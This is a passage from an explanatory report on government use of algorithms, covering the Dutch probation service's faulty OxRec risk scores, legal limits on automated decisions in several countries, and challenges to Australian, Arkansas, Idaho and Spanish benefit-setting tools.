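The error in the weight is small, but it can change a person's risk category. In a Cox regression, a weight w multiplies a person's rate of reoffending by e^w. Drug problems should multiply the rate by 1.77, but the software multiplied it by 1.67. Leaving aside an adjustment for the Netherlands, someone whose two-year risk would be 32.5% without drug problems has a risk of 1 − 0.675^1.77, or 50.1%, with them, which is high. The software would have calculated 48.1%, which is medium.

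The service had also adapted the model in ways that no software test would reveal. Definitions differed for 11 of the 13 questions. In the Swedish data, for example, people were employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch officers also counted volunteering and caring for children. The service had no data on severe mental illness such as psychosis, so the software treated everyone as not having it, which lowered the scores of those who did.

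### How many scores were wrong

The Inspectorate listed every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, and calculated the score for each using both the correct formula and the service's version.

| Type of reoffending | Same risk category | Category too low | Category too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 78.8% | 14.4% | 6.7% |
| Violent | 94.2% | 4.2% | 1.7% |

Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), states that the service had assessed the risk incorrectly in "approximately a quarter of the recommendations". The simulation does not support any figure for actual recommendations, because it used invented combinations instead of real people. The service used OxRec about 44,000 times a year, so if real cases had resembled the simulated ones, about 9,200 a year would have received the wrong category for general reoffending.

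The true number may well be lower than 21%. A list of all combinations gives each one equal weight, so a yes-or-no characteristic such as severe mental illness would be present in half of them, although it is much rarer in reality. The Inspectorate's correct version also used migration background, which the service had removed because using it would have been direct discrimination, so part of the 21% comes from a change the law required.

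Seena Fazel, one of the tool's developers, disputed the findings in an email quoted in NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026). Fazel said that the errors arose in the local software, which the developers had no part in installing, and that the Inspectorate had overstated the effect. According to Fazel, the average difference in predicted risk was about 1% in simulated data for 100,000 people, and no more than 3% of people in comparable groups have a severe mental illness.

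Fazel's point about rarity is good, but an average error can be small because large errors in opposite directions cancel out. In the Inspectorate's simulation of general reoffending, about three-quarters of the scores were too low, by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and the rest were too high, by an average of 6.2 points. Overall, the scores averaged only about 2 points too low, although the average size of an error was about 5 points. If Fazel's 1% is also an average of highs and lows, there could still be serious mistakes about individuals.

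Fazel also rejected the claim that the tool relies on old Swedish data, since the developers had adapted it for the Netherlands. Both sides are partly right. The developers tested the model on 15,401 Dutch people, found that it greatly overestimated their risk, and multiplied every prediction by the same factor to correct the average. But they kept the Swedish weights, so the adjustment could not improve how the model ranked people by risk. The area under the curve, the ranking measure from the Latin American audit, was 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands.

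The service could narrow the dispute by running the answers from real cases through the correct formula. That would show how many scores were wrong, but not how many recommendations were wrong.

### Consequences and suspension

Nobody knows whether the faulty scores changed any sentence. The officers' final judgement matched the OxRec category in 78% of cases, but the Inspectorate couldn't tell how often they would have reached the same judgement without OxRec. Jessica Westerik, director of the largest of the three organisations, said in DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) that early releases or longer sentences were possible but very unlikely. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), an MP asked whether the government knew of anyone who had provably received an unjustly heavy punishment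 because of the tool, and the state secretary answered no. That answer is weak reassurance, because the state secretary had acknowledged that officials could not reconstruct how the scores had influenced the advice.

The Inspectorate warned the three organisations in July 2025, and they suspended OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the findings became public. State secretary Van Bruggen (2026), in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*, defended the seven-month delay by saying that officers needed new working arrangements first. During the suspension, officers assess risk without the tool, and colleagues check their work. The service intends to bring OxRec back after a full check of the software, according to Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026).

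It also has to decide whether to keep neighbourhood and income as variables, since both can stand in for ethnic origin. The law professor Gijs van Dijck raised this problem about the neighbourhood score in 2020. The service replied that neighbourhood changed the result by only 0 to 2% on average. The Inspectorate argued that a variable with so little effect probably does not improve the predictions enough to justify the risk of discrimination.

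### Tests when installing a model

Inspectors found that the service had too few software tests to detect the faults. A basic test is to rerun published examples. The agency asks the developer for complete cases with the expected results and enters them on the screens officials use. The examples have to cover every branch of the calculation. For OxRec, that means a long-term prisoner, a short-term prisoner and someone who has not been in prison, each with and without drug problems. Testing only short-term prisoners would not have revealed the swap, because the software happened to choose the right formula for that group.

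The agency should then compare the software with the publication line by line, including each weight. This check would have exposed the 0.512. A programmer who has not seen the agency's code should also write the formula again from the publication, and the agency should run both versions on the same cases. For a tool with 13 multiple-choice questions, it can test every possible combination of answers, as the Inspectorate did. For a larger model, it can use a random sample of old files.

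Any difference beyond rounding should count as a failure. Comparing only the categories would miss errors such as a score of 35% instead of 37%, since both are medium. The agency should list its deliberate changes, such as leaving out migration background, and test them separately so that they do not hide accidental ones.

These tests check whether the software follows the formula, but not whether the formula suits the people it scores. To check the definitions, two officers can fill in the same 100 files, one using the developer's definitions and the other using the agency's. If the scores differ a lot, the agency should adopt the original definitions or refit the model on its own data.

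The connections between tools need testing too. The service uses three further tools for men accused or convicted of sexual offences, and the Inspectorate found their software to be correct. Their manuals require a combined score when an officer uses more than one, but the software did not calculate it, so officers had to combine the results themselves. The threshold for "high" risk also differs between tools. In one of the three, it starts at a 19.6% risk of reoffending, compared with 50% for general reoffending in OxRec.

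For every decision, the agency should also log the answers, the score, and the versions of the rules, model and thresholds it used. The Inspectorate could trace the OxRec faults back to 2018 because the service had kept the history of its code. The log can also record the official's own estimate before the score appears. OxRec officers saw the score first and gave their final judgement immediately afterwards, so there was no earlier estimate to compare with that judgement.

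Finally, as Australia's compliance framework showed, the agency should rerun all the tests after every repair. The probation service corrected the swapped formulas in autumn 2025, but the state secretary's letter to parliament in February 2026 did not make clear whether the service had also corrected the six-month rule. If it had not, repairing the swap caused the service to start applying the wrong formula to people with short prison terms.

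## Deciding what a learned model may do

The Dutch probation service used OxRec to advise its officers. It could instead have used the formula only to choose which cases a second officer should read, or sent the risk category straight to the court. The software would have had the same faults in each role, but they would have harmed people in different ways. An agency should decide what a learned model may do before buying one, and much of the law that applies depends on that decision.

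### Four possible roles

An agency can decide against using a learned model. Landau and colleagues recommend that designers always consider this option, and that they keep a way to withdraw a model if people cannot challenge its results. Without a model there are no labels to correct or weights to explain, and the agency can spend the money on repairing rules or hiring staff. But a faulty old process may then continue, with officials choosing cases by untested habits.

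A model can select cases for checking. The model in the first invented example found 60 wrong claims by flagging 150. With the same base rate of 10%, random selection would need about 600 checks to find as many, and 540 of the people checked would have done nothing wrong, compared with 90 for the model. The model reduces the number of people checked, but the remaining checks may fall mainly on one group, and they can delay payments.

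A model can also advise an official. It can find the relevant payslip in a long file, and the official can notice things that are not in the data. Coglianese distinguishes a model that supplies one input among several from one that sets a default, which takes effect unless an official overrides it. Overriding a default takes extra work. Nevada's draft appeal rulings are close to defaults, since a referee who disagrees with a draft has to write new text.

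Finally, a model can decide alone. This is the fastest arrangement, and speed matters to claimants too. American states paid 97% of unemployment claims on time before the COVID-19 pandemic and under 60% when applications surged, according to Martin and colleagues. But when a model decides alone, a wrong decision takes effect before anyone has read the file. An agency can reduce this danger by letting the model approve claims but not reject them, and sending the rest to officials. It should also promise not to reclaim money from honest people whom the model approved by mistake, or they will later owe money because of the model's errors.

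### The case for keeping learned models out

Opponents of the French family benefit model want a ban, and a more accurate model would not satisfy them. A score describes outcomes for other people with similar records. Suppose 100 households each have a 40% chance of a large overpayment, and the estimate is exactly right. The agency has paid 60 of them correctly but treats all 100 as suspects. None of the 60 can disprove the score with a document, because the score does not describe what that household did.

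Predicting what people will do is also difficult. In pairs of Dutch people where one reoffended and the other did not, OxRec gave the wrong person the higher risk score about a third of the time. A benefit model has an easier task in one respect, because it estimates whether an existing claim is wrong, which an official can check.

Members of the French parliament raised a constitutional objection as well when France proposed to let agencies decide individual cases by algorithm alone. They challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation. They argued that an agency using a self-learning algorithm could not know which rules it had applied, and that citizens have a right to see the rules published. Nobody in parliament chose the weights in the family benefit model, whereas somebody with legal authority chose the €1,500 income limit in the written system.

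Machine learning may also make discrimination harder to prove. Coglianese, who supports its careful use, expects few successful constitutional equality claims against American agencies, partly because it is difficult to show how an algorithm used a characteristic such as race. Coglianese concludes that the law poses no general barrier to these models, but to someone a model has treated unfairly, the difficulty of proof is a reason not to use one. Ferrari Zumbini, in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Comparative Studies*, argues more generally that automation makes transparency, access to reasons and human oversight harder to ensure.

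These arguments are strongest against a model that refuses or reduces a benefit, either alone or through an official who follows its advice. They are weaker against a model that selects claims to check, because an agency that cannot check everyone has to choose somehow. Choosing at random would treat everyone alike, but it would put many more people with correct claims through a check to find the same number of errors.

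### The case for allowing them under conditions

Coglianese argues for comparing a model with the officials an agency really has, because officials get tired, forget things and give too much weight to the first figure they see. Michigan's fraud investigators show how poor human decisions can be.

A model also allows tests that are impossible with people. A tester can change one answer in thousands of files and compare the model's scores, but a caseworker cannot decide every file a second time without remembering the first result.

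But being able to test a model helps only if someone runs the tests, as Rotterdam and the Dutch probation service showed. The argument for allowing models therefore depends on whether the agency is willing to test them and publish the results.

Coglianese sets three preconditions for using a learned model. The agency must be able to state its goal mathematically, have data on many similar past cases, and keep that data current as the world changes. Reading X-rays for a miners' lung disease benefit could meet these conditions. Deciding whether an asylum seeker has a well-founded fear of persecution probably could not, because the circumstances are often unique. Even a benefit model can fail the first condition, because an agency that wants both accuracy and equal treatment of groups must decide how many extra errors to accept to narrow a gap between groups, and the law may not specify how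 many.

If a model meets the conditions, Coglianese suggests running it alongside officials for a time before relying on it, and evaluating it early, while the agency still has staff who can do the work without it. In this view, high stakes make any real gain in accuracy more valuable, so they are not a reason to refuse a model.

Martin and colleagues agree that agencies need safeguards but object to applying the same set to every use. They argue that if a right to opt out of AI covered software that checks forms for blank entries, an agency might have to run two systems side by side, which would slow down everyone's claim. They want scrutiny to grow with the model's autonomy. They base this approach on *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 US Supreme Court ruling under which courts weigh what a person stands to lose, how much an extra procedure would reduce errors, and what it would cost the government.

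This approach is sensible for tools that read documents. It is harder to apply to scores, because an agency has to know how much a score influences officials before it can decide how much scrutiny the score needs.

### Evidence that could change minds

A pilot in which officials and the model decide the same randomly chosen claims separately, and expert reviewers then establish the right answer, would test the main factual claims on both sides. Here is an invented result for 1,000 claims:

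| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Official right | 860 | 40 |
| Official wrong | 60 | 40 |

The officials made 100 mistakes and the model made 80, so the model's error rate was 2 percentage points lower. The margin of error for this difference is 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, where b is the number of claims only the officials got wrong, c is the number only the model got wrong, and n is the total number of claims. With b = 60 and c = 40, the margin is almost 2 points, so the model's true advantage could be anywhere from close to zero to about 4 points.

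The table also shows that the benefit of a model's advice depends on how officials use it. An official who accepted the model's 60 better answers and corrected its 40 separate mistakes would leave only 40 errors, while one who approved every answer would leave 80.

Sceptics of learned models should be more willing to accept one if, in such a pilot, it makes fewer wrongful cuts than officials do in every large group of claimants, and if people who challenge its results succeed as often as those with equally good cases did before. Supporters should reconsider if the model does no better than a short list of written indicators, if officials rarely correct it, or if people with correct claims in one group still face many more checks than those in other groups after the agency has tried to fix the problem.

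No pilot would settle all of the disagreement. A person who thinks it wrong to treat someone as a suspect because of what similar people did will not change their mind when the error rate falls from 10% to 8%. That question is for legislators, and several countries have already set legal limits.

### France, Finland and Germany: decisions without an official

The French Constitutional Council upheld the law in June 2018, but only because it came with limits. An agency that decides by algorithm alone has to say so in the decision and explain the algorithm's main features on request. It may not decide this way if the explanation would reveal a protected secret, or if the algorithm uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. The person can appeal within the administration, and whoever hears the appeal may not rely on the algorithm alone.

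The Council added that the agency must control the algorithm and how it changes, so that it can explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to them. It concluded that an agency cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

This does not ban every learned model. The family benefit model keeps fixed weights for several years, so it does not revise itself. A neural network with frozen weights does not revise itself either, but the agency probably could not explain it in the detail the Council required. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale used the same wording about explanation. Its stated aim was to prevent automatic decisions by algorithms that the administration cannot explain, and it gave deep learning as an example.

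Finland has had a stricter rule in force since 1 May 2023, under *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen* (Finlands författningssamling, 2023). An authority may decide a case without an official only if nothing in it requires case-by-case judgement, or if an official has already made that judgement. The decision must follow processing rules drawn up in advance from the law. The authority must tell the person that the decision was automatic. It must also offer a free review, decided by an official, unless it granted everything the person asked for.

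In *Automated decision-making* (2024), KEHA Centre, a Finnish employment agency, justifies its own system. A person writes the processing rules, including those that choose which cases go to an official. The agency uses no learning AI or other probabilistic logic, and for at least five years it can show which rules decided a given case. The rules can also cover questions the statute leaves open to interpretation, if the agency has an established practice of deciding such cases the same way. A learned model might find the same practice in old files, but in Finland a person has to write it down and take responsibility for it.

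Under an exception for reviews, Finnish Customs has since January 2024 allowed its computer to decide a request that presents a new claim or new evidence, but only in the customer's favour. An official makes every adverse decision. Other agencies could divide decisions the same way, because a wrong approval usually harms a claimant less than a wrong refusal.

Germany's limits on fully automatic decisions depend on the type of decision. Since 2017, section 35a of its administrative procedure act has allowed them only if a specific legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Gesetze Bayern's *Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* contains one such provision, for broadcasting fee notices. Tax and social benefits have their own procedural codes (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer 2026, *Germany*). The social code has a looser test, allowing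 a fully automatic decision unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case.

Section 35a does not mention learned models, so it would not stop a legislature from authorising one for a decision without discretion. But the statute gives such a decision one correct answer, which a written rule can calculate. A model would be useful mainly where the law leaves room for judgement, which is where section 35a requires an official.

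### Data protection law and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The main exception for governments applies when a law authorises the decision and contains suitable safeguards. The article covers decisions made with written rules as well as those made with learned models.

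For years, an organisation could argue that Article 22 did not apply because an employee made the final decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice limited when organisations could use that argument, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on it when refusing a loan.

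The reasoning should matter to any agency whose officials nearly always follow a score. However, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report the criticism that the new test could leave people with less protection, because a score's influence on a decision may be difficult to prove, while the old test required only establishing whether a person took part, which is fairly easy. The Dutch inspectors had this problem with OxRec when they could not tell how much the scores had influenced the officers' judgements.

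The UK replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it, and the organisation must consider how far the decision depended on profiling. Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data. Article 22C gives people the right to be informed about the decision, make representations, have a person intervene and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. The UK now generally permits automated decisions with safeguards, whereas the EU prohibits them with exceptions.

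In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) points out that the safeguards in Article 22C don't apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. Huq argues that officials' separate duty under UK public law to make reasonable inquiries should cover these decisions.

### The EU AI Act and Canada's directive

The EU's AI Act (2024) applies more broadly to systems that advise officials. It treats AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Suppliers must manage risks, control the quality of training data and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Agencies must assign competent staff to oversee the systems, assess their effect on fundamental rights before first use, and tell people when a system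 makes or helps to make a decision about them.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for systems of this kind, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a planner should confirm the date in the current text. For systems that public authorities are already using when the duties start, the deadline is August 2030.

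The Act has gaps. It excludes software that only applies rules written by people, so it would not cover another scheme like Robodebt. It also exempts systems that do narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people. It is debatable whether a model that only picks files for inspection "evaluates eligibility".

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds most federal departments. It covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, including systems that follow written rules. A department answers a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, based on how serious and reversible its effects are. Requirements for notice, explanation, outside review and human involvement increase with the level, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision. The design is close to what Martin and colleagues recommend. The directive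 does not bind the provinces, which run most social assistance. Australia has yet to finish the legal framework that the Robodebt inquiry recommended.

### Models that shape a decision without making it

Most of these rules have their strictest safeguards where a computer decides alone:

| Rules | Model decides alone | Model advises an official | Model selects cases to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2018 ruling | Agency must be able to explain it, and it may not revise itself unchecked | Limits on sole reliance do not apply | Limits on sole reliance do not apply |
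| Finland | Written rules only | Outside the 2023 law | Written rules, if the choice is between computer and official |
| Germany, section 35a | Specific legal basis and no discretion | No strong barriers | No strong barriers |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Covered if the official relies heavily on the score | Usually outside |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Permitted with safeguards | Outside if involvement is meaningful | Usually outside |
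| EU AI Act | High-risk duties | High-risk duties | Open to argument |
| Canada | A person must decide at the top two levels | Covered | Covered if it forms part of an assessment of the person |

The Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH) does not count a decision as automated under the Finnish act when its system drafts the decision and an officer verifies and finalises it. That is reasonable if the officer really checks the draft. In Germany, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer write, authorities have barely used full automation, but decision-support algorithms are already common in many fields. The strictest limits therefore apply to the systems that authorities use least.

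Selection can determine who loses money even when officials do their work well. In the earlier invented comparison, a model flagged 18 correct claims from people of Dutch origin and 180 from people of foreign origin. Suppose officials never see the score, examine every flagged file and wrongly cut 20% of these claims in each group. About 4 people of Dutch origin and 36 of foreign origin would lose money. The rules on solely automated decisions would not normally apply, because a person made every decision. Yet the model caused the entire difference between the groups, since officials treated both alike.

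Selecting a file for review can also harm the applicant before an official opens it, as it did the Dutch parents who waited months for childcare payments. The data protection authority did not treat the selections as automated decisions because officials later reviewed the files. But no official had chosen to delay the money, so there is a good argument that the delay was an automated decision with a significant effect.

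Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *AutAD Due Process New Problems New Solutions*, proposes a third legal category, hybrid decisions, between human and automated ones. An official's signature would then no longer be enough to make a decision count as human, though legislators would still have to say how much influence a model must have for a decision to count as hybrid. Without waiting for legislation, an agency can adopt a policy that anyone whose payment a model's score helped to delay, reduce or stop gets the same notice and human review as someone whose case a computer decided alone.

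## Giving reasons that a person can challenge

Sending everyone the same notice achieves little if it is as incomplete as Dana's, which left out the two wage figures and did not explain how the computer had treated the late figure.

### Five parts of contestability

An agency can test contestability if it breaks it into five parts.

| What the person needs | How the agency can test it | Dana's case |
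|---|---|---|
| To know what a computer did | Ask outside readers of the notice which steps a computer carried out | Missing |
| To see the data | Compare the notice with the data in the decision log | Missing |
| To see the rule, or the factors that counted | Ask a reader to work out the result again from the notice | Missing |
| To have grounds that would change the result | List the evidence that would reverse the decision, and check that a claimant could get it | Present: the payslips |
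| To reach someone who can change the result | Count how often that person has done so | Present: the tribunal |

An agency can measure how often its notices leave people unable to find the mistake in a wrong decision. It takes 50 notices about decisions it has since found to be wrong, gives them to people outside the agency along with the papers the claimants had, and counts how many readers spot the mistake. If 10 do, the notices fail about 80% of the time, give or take 11 points.

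### Comparing rules with models

Critics often compare a learned model with a clear, published rule, and supporters compare it with a secretive bureaucracy. Four versions of Dana's benefit give a fairer comparison:

| Arrangement | What the person can still have | What the person loses |
|---|---|---|
| Published rule | All five parts | Nothing, if the notice is good |
| Secret rule | The data and a reviewer | The rule, and most of the grounds with it |
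| Published rule, applied to files that a learned model selected | All five parts for the amount | The reasons for the selection, and usually any way to dispute it |
| Learned model that sets or refuses the benefit | The data, a list of factors and a reviewer | Most of the grounds, even after full disclosure |

Publishing the secret rule completely solves the problem of its secrecy. Once Dana can read that the computer uses the month of payment, Dana can compare that rule with the statute and object to it.

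Publication helps much less when the decision comes from a machine learning model. A French family can look up the weight that the family benefit model gives to having a grown child at home. If the child lives there, the family has nothing to correct. It could still argue that no law authorises the model or that the model discriminates, but arguing discrimination requires data about thousands of other households.

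When a machine-learning model selects which cases officials check, a person can still dispute the resulting debt, because an official calculated it under the published rule, but cannot dispute being checked. The Dutch officials who checked childcare claims could not have told parents why they were selected, because nobody had told the officials. The British government keeps many of its selection criteria secret.

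Adding machine learning makes decisions harder to challenge, especially when its output is itself the reason for a refusal. But whether a person has the power to change the result does not depend on the type of software. A claimant is better off with an official who can disregard a published score than with a fixed formula that nobody may override, such as the one Australia has adopted for home care.

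### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

The Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) determines how much home care the Australian government funds for an older person under its Support at Home programme. When the programme began, its eight ongoing funding levels ranged from roughly $11,000 to $78,000 a year.

The government had a good reason to want more consistency. Greg Pugh, a senior health department official, told a Senate hearing that under the old system, people with similar needs got very different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, officials approved 20–25% of home care packages at the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60%, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

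An assessor visits or telephones the person and enters the answers in the tool, along with the results of whichever of 11 clinical tests apply. About 24% of assessments are done by telephone. One algorithm then sets the funding level, and another sets the person's priority in the queue. Assessors can also write notes in free-text boxes. These notes are not an input to the algorithm, but they help the assessor write a support plan afterwards.

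Emails and briefings in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) show that the funding algorithm has three layers. The first measures what the person can do, the second measures how well existing help meets their needs, and the third adds "compounding factors" that make a case more complex. In an October 2025 email, an official wrote that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The official also explained that the Aged Care Rules contain the first two layers but not the regression equations of the third.

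The tool's first two layers are rule-based, but the third is probably a simple learned model, because it consists of regression equations and the department built the algorithm on 22,000 trial assessments. The department nevertheless insists that the tool is a rule-based process and not AI (HelloCare, 2025), and ANAO's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* also describes a rules-based algorithm.

### How assessors lost the override

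During the trials, assessors could override the tool using buttons on its screens. Official guidance from May 2025 still allowed them to accept or adjust the result, according to HelloCare. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data on the assumption that the classification would at first run alongside people's funding decisions. It advised running such a system for a period with no direct effect on funding, and did not examine whether the system was good enough to replace a human decision-maker.

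The department withdrew the guidance before the new Aged Care Act took effect on 1 November 2025. In the replacement manual, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2025) told assessors not to refer to the old guide. From then on, they had to accept the tool's level for ongoing home support and could override it only to recommend a short-term programme, such as end-of-life care, or a place in a care home. A prepared answer on whether assessors could override the result for First Nations people began with "No".

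The department explained that section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 sets strict criteria for each level and does not allow a different one. The override function stayed in the software, so the department planned to monitor its use and raise any improper overrides with the organisations that employ the assessors. The Medical Republic reported that the decision to remove the override was made before the 2024–25 budget. If so, the May 2025 guidance described a power that the government had already decided to remove.

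Legally, an official called an assessment delegate still makes every decision. Independent senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson of the health department replied that the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly, and added, "The decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm". The department also argued that the algorithm does not replace assessors because it relies on what they enter, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*.

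Control over the entries is not enough, as an invented example shows. Ruth has severe arthritis, and her husband lifts her in and out of bed. The assessor accurately records this help and notes in a free-text box that the husband's back is failing. The tool gives Ruth level 3, but the assessor believes she needs level 5. The delegate can request a correction within 42 days, but only if an entry is wrong, and none is. Ruth can ask for a review within 28 days, but the reviewer is presumably bound by the same criteria as the delegate. Ruth has good medical grounds for a higher level, but the criteria do not recognise them.

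Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* reports another criticism, that each of the 11 clinical tests has its own error rate and the errors compound when the tool combines the results. They may, but errors in different tests can also cancel out. The department could check whether they compound by having two assessors examine the same 200 people separately and comparing the funding levels. The article points out, more convincingly, that no studies compare the tool's results with the services people turn out to need.

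### What the reviews changed

Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that people asked the department to review 989 decisions between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. The department had finalised 606 of the 989 reviews.

| Outcome of review | Requests | Share of finalised requests |
|---|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
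| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Outcome not given | 65 | 11% |

Reviewers affirmed or changed 224 decisions, and changed 59% of them. At the earlier Senate hearing, the department had reported 24 changes in 181 finalised reviews, or 13%. As with Michigan's appeals, neither percentage is the tool's error rate. An affirmed result may also mean only that the algorithm followed its rules, which would not help Ruth.

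Fewer than 1% of assessments led to a request, assuming the department kept to its 2024–25 pace of more than 200,000 a year, or about 117,000 in seven months. Some people who made no request will have been content with the result. But the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) warned that a system relying on complaints puts an undue burden on older people, particularly those who are vulnerable or lack the confidence or support to complain. The Inspector-General also believed that the tool works partly as a way to ration care. If so, a reviewer who considers only whether the assessor filled in the form correctly will not address the underlying dispute over how much care the government is willing to fund.

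### The Ombudsman's findings and the plans for 2027

The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation into automated aged care assessments in April 2026. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners welcomed the investigation and called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review.

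The Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors had no authority to replace a result, even one they judged clinically inappropriate. The department's public information did not adequately explain how answers turned into results, and without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". The department had also failed to follow two recommendations of the Robodebt inquiry. One was for a route to review, plain-language explanations, and published business rules and algorithms. The other was for a body to audit automated decisions.

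The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks earlier. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a person's result. The information should be judged by whether they can, because a description that is not enough to recalculate the funding level leaves out part of the rule.

The department replied by citing the 22,000 trial assessments in 2023 and the 2024–25 assessments, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Neither side's evidence shows how often the tool is wrong, because the Ombudsman did not test the clinical results.

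The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to its escalation process for complex cases. Liao writes that under this process, assessors can change the tool's inputs, but the algorithm still sets the funding.

The opposition senator Anne Ruston had already proposed a bill that would go further. It would let qualified assessors vary a result, require the department to explain in each notice how it used the tool, and give anyone assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment. These changes would repair three of the five parts. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the Senate passed the bill against the government's votes and that the minister promised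 the government's own form of human oversight. According to Aged Care Insite, the bill then stalled when Labor moved to shut down debate on it.

In late November 2026 a parliamentary committee also recommended letting clinicians override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) says the recommendation came from a Senate committee's interim report, in which the committee blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care. The tool may well add to delays by giving people too low a priority, but people were already waiting before the override ban. About 113,150 were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, according to ANAO.

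The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year. The new route will help people like Ruth only if the reviewer is allowed to depart from the criteria in the rules. In June 2026 the government made an exception for a whole group by creating a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, because the tool had repeatedly underestimated how urgent their cases were. An assessor with the power to override the tool could have dealt with the first such case on the day of the visit.

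### What disclosure revealed in Arkansas and Idaho

In 2016 Arkansas stopped letting nurses decide how many hours of home care disabled people on Medicaid should receive. Nurses instead asked a long list of questions, and an algorithm used about 60 of the answers to put each person in a category with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, and the nurse could not tell her why.

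Kevin De Liban, the clients' lawyer, obtained the algorithm's details through litigation. Comparing them with clients' files revealed faults that no single client could have found. The software company had installed a version that ignored diabetes. It had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours of care, usually too few. Some assessors' answers were literally accurate but absurd, such as recording no foot problems for a person whose foot had been amputated.

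The clients won on two grounds, neither of which required a judge to decide whether 32 hours were enough for Tammy Dobbs. A federal judge held that the state's notices violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because they did not give people the specific reasons for a cut. That ruling gave people better reasons. In 2018, a state judge struck down the rule, and with it the formula for everyone, because the department had adopted it without properly informing the public.

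Idaho's formula is closer to a learned model. In 2011 the state changed how it set individual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, using a regression fitted to past spending. Many budgets fell sharply. When people asked why, the state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. In a case now known as *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal judge ordered the state to hand over the formula, which was a spreadsheet.

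Experts working with the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented the claimants, found that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its records before fitting the formula, because they contained errors or made no sense. The state had not properly checked the results against what people needed, and the formula worked differently in different parts of Idaho. In 2016 the judge held that the budgets were arbitrary and breached due process, and ordered the state to improve the formula, test it regularly and give people better notices and help with appeals.

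Seeing only the weights would not have helped any one claimant in Idaho much. A person who learned that a certain answer lowered the budget by $3,000 could not have shown that the amount was wrong. The claimants won because they sued as a group and their experts also saw the training data. For a learned model, the "rule" that an agency has to disclose therefore includes the data and the test results. Arkansas's clients needed less information, since comparing the code with the published categories exposed the mistakes.

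### Spain's BOSCO ruling

Spanish electricity companies use government software called BOSCO to check who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. It applies written rules about income, family size and pensions. In 2018 Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, asked for BOSCO's source code. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security.

Spain's transparency council ordered the release of technical documents and test results, but not the code. Using these, Civio reported that the program was refusing people who met the legal conditions, including some who received widows' pensions and some large families. Two courts then upheld the refusal to release the code.

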